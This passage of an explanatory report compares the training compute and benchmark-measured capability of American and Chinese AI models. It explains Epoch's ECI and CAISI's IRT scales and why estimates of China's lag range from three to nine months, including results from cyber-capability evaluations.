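| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | US | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | China | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |
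| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | China | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |

Epoch's confidence labels depend more on whether a model is open than on which country it comes from. Epoch is as confident in its compute figure for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released, as in its figure for DeepSeek. It is as unsure about Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max as it is about GPT-5. Most leading American models are closed, and Epoch gives no figure for many of them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from November 2025 and labeled "Unknown".

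The American lead in training compute in 2025 depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 took about 4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 took about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max and 119 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. All four were leading products of their companies, so each comparison is reasonable. The two American models came out within a month of each other, but by these estimates Grok 4 took nearly 8 times as much compute as GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5 has a higher ECI score than Grok 4.

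For 2026, there is much evidence about training compute only for Chinese models. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5 and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, but both of those models date from summer 2025. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If OpenAI had kept to that trend, its flagship a year after GPT-5 would have taken about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 34 times as much as V4-Pro.

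The limited public information about the size of the 2026 American models doesn't clearly support such an extrapolation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 post by the blogger scaling01, reports estimates of about 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, close to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and a rumour of 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. These are total parameters, but the formula requires active parameters and token counts. The compute gap in 2026 could be modest against OpenAI's released models and very large against Anthropic's biggest one, but outsiders can't tell.

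### National shares

Some charts add up the compute of all models instead of comparing a pair. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the writer Dror Poleg, sums the estimated training compute of the models published each year in Epoch's database of notable models, and divides the total between the United States, China and everyone else. The two countries account for nearly all of it. A model with developers in several countries counts equally towards each. The totals exclude models without a numerical estimate.

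Under the first rule, half the compute of any Gemini model with an estimate would be counted under the rest of the world, because Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The second rule affects the result more, because it excludes most of the recent American frontier models while keeping the open Chinese models.

Epoch's figures cover at least 14 American and Chinese models first published in 2025, counting updated versions separately. The five American models account for 95% of the compute used to train these five and the nine Chinese models. That share depends heavily on two models from one company, Grok 3 and Grok 4, one of which has a speculative figure. Without them, the American share falls to 68%, and the US lead shrinks from about 19:1 to about 2:1.

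Counting models instead of FLOP also gives a ratio of about two to one. Epoch AI finds that American developers made over half of the known large-scale models and Chinese developers a quarter, a share that has been growing. This method counts a model the same whether it took 10^24 FLOP or a hundred times more, so it is a better measure of how many organisations can afford large runs than of how much computing the largest runs use.

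Trends over time depend less on any single model. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the ten largest training runs to date in China with the ten largest elsewhere, updating both lists as new models appeared. Since late 2021, the computing used in these runs had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached. A slightly different statistical model put Chinese growth at 3.5-fold a year, which shortened the time to a year and a half.

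Epoch had no compute estimates for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred them from benchmark scores. It reports that doing so barely changed the trend. However, those 11 estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute relates to ability, because they are themselves based on measured ability. DeepSeek's training compute has since grown more slowly than the Chinese trend, tripling from V3 to V4-Pro in roughly a year and a half, although one developer is weak evidence about a whole country.

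### How little of a laboratory's compute the final run takes

Even an accurate figure for the final run would cover only a small part of a laboratory's computing. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute goes to the final runs of released models. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took total spending from the companies' filings before their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. They then calculated the cost of each company's final runs from estimated FLOP, utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

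| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

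By these figures, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on total R&D compute. Against Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 23. The figures cover slightly different periods, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP may be smaller than the gap in dollars. Still, comparing only named models can evidently miss much of the American advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025 was over ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

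Serving users also takes a large share of compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of the company's compute. Their share was probably higher when labs were smaller. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the compute used to train its flagship model only tripled from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

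By a rough calculation that assumes 30% utilisation, OpenAI could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in a day and a half with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has far fewer chips, but it could repeat V4-Pro's in a little over four days with the 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan attribute to it. In practice, neither company could devote every chip to one run. OpenAI's larger stock lets it run many more experiments and serve far more users.

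Most of a country's compute does not belong to its leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Google rents out many of its chips, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had the least compute of the five, about 615,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's estimate, or a third of OpenAI's total. It still carried out the largest publicly known training run, because it put enough of its chips into one model.

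### Compute that the figures leave out, and what the rest buys

The six-times formula uses parameters and pre-training tokens, so it covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers. This stage has become a large part of training. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. DeepSeek likewise trained specialists for V4 and merged them.

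Epoch's database has a separate field for post-training compute, according to DataHub, which redistributes the database. The field is hard to fill because chip utilisation is uncertain during reinforcement learning, when a model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

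Updated versions of the same model suggest that the compute missing from the listed totals matters. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for both the April 2025 release and the July "Thinking" version. The ECI score rose from 139.4 to 145.3 between the two versions, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Alibaba must have used some compute to improve the model, but the listed total didn't change.

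Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, released within a month of each other in early 2025, show the most striking mismatch between training compute and ability. Grok 3 used roughly 88 times as much training compute, but their ECI scores are nearly equal, at 138.7 and 139.3. The comparison favors R1 because it is a reasoning model, and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch scored is not. R1 writes out a long chain of working before it answers, so it made up for some of its smaller training run by using more compute on each question.

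The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer match for Grok 3, because neither is a reasoning model. It scores 136.5, about two points below Grok 3 and with overlapping uncertainty ranges, but Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute to train. Reasoning can't explain that gap, though better algorithms, better data and distillation from stronger models might. DeepSeek has since cut the compute per token further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with at most 16 billion active parameters, a third of V4-Pro's, and reports that it performs as well as V4-Pro before post-training. Trained on the same number of tokens, such a model would take a third of V4-Pro's training FLOP or less, so a chart of training compute would show DeepSeek falling further behind.

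## How is a lag in months worked out?

Training compute is a poor guide to ability, as the near-tie between Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 showed, so analysts also test the finished models and express the difference in time. If the best Chinese model today is as capable as an American model from last February, China trails by the number of months since February. The hard part is deciding which past American model is as capable as today's best Chinese one.

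### Why months require a single scale

A benchmark can separate two models only if testers ran both on it and it was neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a benchmark that is too hard and one that is too easy. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older and much easier test. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some within months. A lag compares models of different ages, so testers may have run the older model on few of the benchmarks they used for the newer one.

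Item response theory (IRT) gets around this. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from one table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

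Models that took different sets of tests can be compared as long as the sets overlap somewhere. Suppose all the questions within a benchmark are equally hard. Model A solves 50% of benchmark Y, and model B solves 73% of Y and 27% of a harder benchmark, Z. A's ability then equals the difficulty of Y, B is one unit above A, and Z is one unit above B. The formula predicts that A would solve about 12% of Z, which it never attempted. Real scores don't match the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to reproducing all of them.

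### CAISI's version and Epoch's

The US government's testers at CAISI use the simple formula, called the one-parameter version because it treats tasks as differing only in difficulty. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted it to the results of 35 models on the individual tasks in 16 benchmarks. The formula assumes that a given rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, and a gain of 200 points triples the odds. That would raise a model's success rate from 20% to 43% on a hard task and from 80% to 92% on an easy one. CAISI's staff still decide by hand how much each subject counts, and they gave equal weight to each of five (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics).

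Epoch's index, the ECI, uses the score on a whole benchmark instead of single tasks, and adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

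| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A lead of ten percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to about five ECI points on WeirdML but only about two on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of American progress, the WeirdML lead is roughly four months and the ARC-AGI lead is less than two, so a percentage gap on a single benchmark can't be read as a length of time. The slope, which is estimated from the data, also determines how much each benchmark influences the result, whereas CAISI fixes the weights by subject.

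Both versions assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The formula predicts most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A lag based on ECI is therefore an average over subjects, and a Chinese developer that concentrated on coding could be less far behind in coding than it is on ECI.

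Epoch's fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of ECI over time is not built into the method. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. As a rough guide, Epoch found when it launched the index that five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch refits all the scores together as new results come in, so an old model's score can change by a few tenths of a point, or occasionally more, without any new test of that model.

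### Epoch's daily count

With all models on one scale, Epoch AI works out the lag between the United States and China as follows.

1. For each country, it keeps only the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out. It drops the earliest model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because its data begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier.
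2. For a given day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far.
3. It looks back for the last time that the leading American model was no better than this. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
4. It counts the time that has passed since then, and repeats the process for the next day.

For 2023 to 2025, this gave lags of four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The 14-month lag is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. American developers also took unusually long to surpass GPT-4. It topped the ECI for about a year, according to Epoch AI, while o1, which had the next-longest stay, was on top for little more than three months.

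For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025 with an ECI of 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced on 25 March, had scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored 146.8. Qwen had therefore matched Gemini but not o3, which was 1.5 points ahead, outside the one-point tolerance. The lag was 4.0 months counting from Gemini's release, or 3.3 months counting from the day o3 overtook Gemini.

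Epoch's description of its method refers to the last time the American leader was no better, which suggests the later starting point. But that would give a lag of 3.3 months, below Epoch's own minimum of four, so Epoch has apparently counted from the release of the matched model. The choice can make a large difference. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, so counting from then would have put China only two or three months behind when it caught up with GPT-4 in May.

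The lag also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before customers could use it. Counting from the announcement would increase Qwen's lag from 3.3 months to 7.1.

After 25 July the lag grew by a day every day, because no Chinese release did noticeably better for the rest of the year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November. By 31 December the best Chinese model still only matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag had grown from 4.0 months to 9.2. The lag would have been the same if American laboratories had released nothing after o3, so later American releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in August, did not contribute to the increase.

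Epoch AI noted at the time that no Chinese model had passed o3. According to the scores it published in September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026.

The one-point tolerance can change the measured lag by months. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.0 and o1 scores 142.7. If those count as equal, DeepSeek was 5.3 months behind when it released the update. If they don't, the best American model it had matched was o1-mini, from September 2024, and the lag was 8.5 months.

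### Turning errors in scores into months

Every ECI score has a margin of error, which can be converted into time by dividing it by the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, an error of three points equals 3 ÷ 14 of a year, or about 2.6 months. Kimi K3, for example, has a score of 157.3 and a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, so its score alone makes the lag uncertain by about two months in either direction. The American models it is compared with have similar intervals, so a one-month difference between two published lags may be due only to error in the scores.

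Non-reasoning models progressed much more slowly, at six points a year, so at that pace three points equal six months. The pace used affects the lag itself as well as its margin of error. A gap of eight points is about seven months at the current pace and 16 months at the old one. If American progress speeds up, a Chinese developer that stays eight points behind will seem to be catching up, because the same gap will convert to fewer months.

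In a newer analysis, Epoch AI replaced the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. It compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because most leading Chinese models are open. Epoch drew new sets of scores at random from its existing benchmark scores, allowing repeats, and refitted the index to each set. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the refits. By that rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months. Both calculations used the same models and scores, with an average gap of eight points.

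Both rules are defensible, but the 5% rule produces the shorter lag because it uses the last date on which the leader was not clearly better. It also tends to shorten the lag of a model tested on few benchmarks, since the model's wide margin of error makes it harder to show that the leader was better.

### Neighbouring models or trend lines

A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01 deals with this in two ways in the July 2026 analysis of Kimi K3. One is to find the American frontier models that score just below and just above the Chinese model, and report the time since each came out as a range. The Qwen example uses the same two starting points. The table gives this range for four Chinese models on their release days, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores without any tolerance.

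| Chinese model | Released | American model just below | American model just above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-mini | o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | o3-pro | GPT-5 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

All of these figures are measured on launch day, which makes the follower's lag look shorter. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, which matched an American model that was by then almost eight months old.

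The width of the range is the time that the lower American model spent at the top. That time is usually short now. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The range doesn't include error in the scores, so a narrow range can seem more precise than it is.

The alternative is to fit a line through each country's frontier models and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because a single early or late launch affects the result less, and because it shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. CAISI also fits lines to frontier models, and estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the result depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses, and a line drawn across a real change of pace, such as the one in September 2024,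 will be inaccurate both before and after the change.

Revising a model's score affects the two methods differently, as Kimi K3 shows. Epoch had no ECI for the model when scaling01 was writing. A conversion from another index gave 158.3, and a calculation from early benchmark results gave 155.5, which scaling01 used. Epoch's September figure was 157.3. On Epoch's September scale, 157.3 and 158.3 both fall between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so both give a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. A score of 155.5 would fall just below GPT-5.3 Codex, giving a range of 5.3 to 7.1 months. scaling01 got the shorter range only because 155.5 lay between the same two models on the scores current in July. On Epoch's American trend line, the lag changes gradually, from about 6.7 months at 155.5 to 5.1 at 157.3 and 4.3 at 158.3.

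### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far look backward, to when the leader had the ability that the follower has today. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. For steady progress:

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ leader's points per year

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ follower's points per year

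Suppose the leader is seven points ahead and gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains 10.5. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. The forward-looking lag is eight months, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Most published lags are backward-looking because a forward-looking lag is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and methods.

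scaling01 calculated both kinds for Kimi K3, and also compared ECI with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores from a company that tests models.

| Measure | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |
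| ECI | Forward to Claude Mythos Preview's level | About 11 |

The choice of index affects the lag more here than the choice between neighbouring models and trend lines. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, just above Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, which gives a lag of 1.6 months. The next model up on the frontier, Claude Fable 5, was 37 days old, which gives a lag of 1.2 months.

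scaling01 trusts ECI more as a measure of general ability. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, and 58% of the total goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, while the difficulty of a benchmark has no effect on how much it counts. Kimi K3 is strong at that kind of work, but it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath. On this view the Artificial Analysis index is a good measure of everyday usefulness, and somebody choosing a model for office work could reasonably prefer the shorter lag. The two indexes also give opposite forecasts. On current trends, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, and never on ECI.

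The 11 months run from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group, to 7 March 2027, when the Chinese trend line reaches the same score. More than three of those months had passed when Kimi K3 appeared, leaving less than eight. The 90% range for the whole period is 8.7 to 14.4 months, assuming the target score is right. Mythos Preview had no ECI score of its own, so scaling01 estimated one of 161, with a range from 158 to 166, by converting its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the index. A five-point change in either direction would move the date by several months.

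The backward-looking lag doesn't reflect an American advance until a Chinese model gets close to it, so it gives poor warning of a sudden jump at the frontier. Mythos Preview, for example, had no effect on this lag because Kimi K3 was far behind it. The forward-looking lag responds to such a jump, but a single model can distort it. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

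Trend lines for single companies also give an earlier date than the line for China as a whole. Counting from Mythos Preview's launch, Moonshot's line reaches 161 in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8. These lines are based on fewer models, and scaling01 picked the two companies partly because they were improving fastest. The starting date is also debatable. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, and counting from then would lengthen the national figure from 11 months to more than 12.

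## Why do published estimates of the lag disagree?

Estimates published since October 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because analysts convert test scores into months of lag in different ways. Much of the rest of the spread comes from earlier choices about which tests to use, which subjects to cover and which models to compare.

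### The latest estimates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. For each open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale meant for comparisons over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so the lag had grown from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The longest recent estimate is Dan Wang's six to nine months, also from November.

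Raschka measures the lag up to the day a developer publishes the weights, which may be later than the day customers can first use the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind. If the weights came out on 27 July, the 95 days began on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Measuring up to 16 July instead would shorten the lag to 84 days. That 11-day difference is small compared with the gap of three months or more between scaling01's results for K3 on two different indexes.

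Most other recent tests concern hacking, and many of them examine GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai (also called Zhipu) launched in August. Their results appear to conflict. Z.ai reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real security flaws, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) likens it to Claude Mythos Preview, released little more than four months earlier. Barry used a version of Epoch's ECI for hacking and estimated a longer lag of 6–7 months for open-weight models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

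The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models were still ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a report of a practical demonstration, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for six releases of the Firefox browser, based on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

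These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is better at some kinds of hacking than at others. Anthropic's comparison covers one ability, building a complete exploit without human help, while an index combines results from different tests.

In November, two House committees concluded from a joint investigation that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites Anthropic's comparison. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence about time, because four or five months is only slightly less than six, and Barry's estimate is at least six. The committees' case is stronger on what Chinese models can now do. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and a free model with similar skills is a problem even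 if it arrives seven months later rather than four.

### Which tests the evaluators chose

The estimated lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five subjects and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test.

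| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 5 |
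| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The first three benchmarks account for most of the American lead, and the average gap on the other six is only four points. The five subjects count equally, and cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in this set, so the first three benchmarks make up half the total weight of the nine. DeepSeek's report included none of these three.

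On the scale that CAISI fitted to these and some older benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro scores 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds:

10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can score less than three points higher, which is why the mathematics benchmarks barely separate the two.

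Sampling error can't explain the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of ±28 points. If GPT-5 was at V4 Pro's level, the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in eight months, so 28 points represents about two weeks of progress.

CAISI took several precautions against an unfair result. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran the model on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. It also controlled how many tokens each model could use and gave them all the same supporting software.

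CAISI's estimate is still open to doubt. Outsiders can't inspect the non-public tests that produce much of the gap, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the department that runs the chip controls, and the department's head, Lutnick, has used CAISI's results to advertise American dominance. Its scores sometimes differ from other evaluators'. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, scored both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 about six points higher than CAISI did. But CAISI's lower scores for American models are hardly evidence of bias against DeepSeek, and a developer has a stronger motive than CAISI to choose flattering benchmarks. The eight-month estimate of the lag in general ability therefore deserves more trust than the two-month estimate.

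The same disagreement arose in June over Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released only two months before, and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's own private benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro and far below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

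Private benchmarks generally show a longer lag than public ones. A 2026 analysis covered eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it, which gave about 110 intervals. Open models were 8–10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune their models for similar questions.

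The private figure may be somewhat too high. Private testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself. American developers have also had more access to some private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, which could have raised its scores and made the American lead look longer. Neither problem would explain why CAISI's tests also found a large gap on PortBench.

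Benchmarks that have become too easy can also hide a gap. SemiAnalysis compares each generation of models on tests from its own time. On four tests from the GPT-3.5 era, GPT-3.5 averaged 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 averaged 39.9, on a scale where 100 is the best result of the era. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 94.1 on the same tests and GPT-4o averaged 95.5. An analyst who kept using those tests would have seen the gap almost disappear, even if American models were still pulling ahead on harder problems.

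A single index can also give a misleading forecast. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The average lag over 18 separate benchmarks showed no such trend and stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index with different contents. This isn't an exact test of the forecast, but 93 days is closer to the 18-benchmark average than to zero.

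### Hacking, mathematics and other subjects

A Chinese model can be ahead of an older American one in some subjects and behind it in others. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was then over five months old. The Chinese model did better on GPQA's science questions, 84% to 79%, and on OTIS-AIME's mathematics, 84% to 67%. It did worse at fixing software on SWE-Bench Verified, 56% to 67%, and on the hacking tasks of CVE-Bench, 51% to 67%. An estimate of China's lag based on the science scores would therefore be shorter than Opus 4's age, while one based on the software scores would be longer.

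Hacking was a weakness of K2 Thinking, but by June 2026 it was a relative strength of GLM-5.2. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months, since GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025. In hacking alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was just over four months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar lag in hacking, but the lag depended on the kind of task. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares its results with the others for the same two Chinese models.

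| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| All subjects (CAISI, CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

Both models trailed further in the simulated network attack than on the short tasks. UK AISI can't tell whether they stopped because they lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

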